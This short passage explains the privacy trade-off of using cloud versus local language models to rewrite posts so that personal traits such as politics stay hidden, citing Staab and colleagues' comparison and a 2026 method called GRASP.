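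Someone who pastes a post into ChatGPT to hide their politics from strangers gives OpenAI the original. Running a model on their own computer avoids this. In Staab and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B came close to GPT-4, but it is too large for most home computers. *GRASP* (2026) trains one small local model to guess the trait, rewrite the text and check whether the rewrite keeps the meaning.
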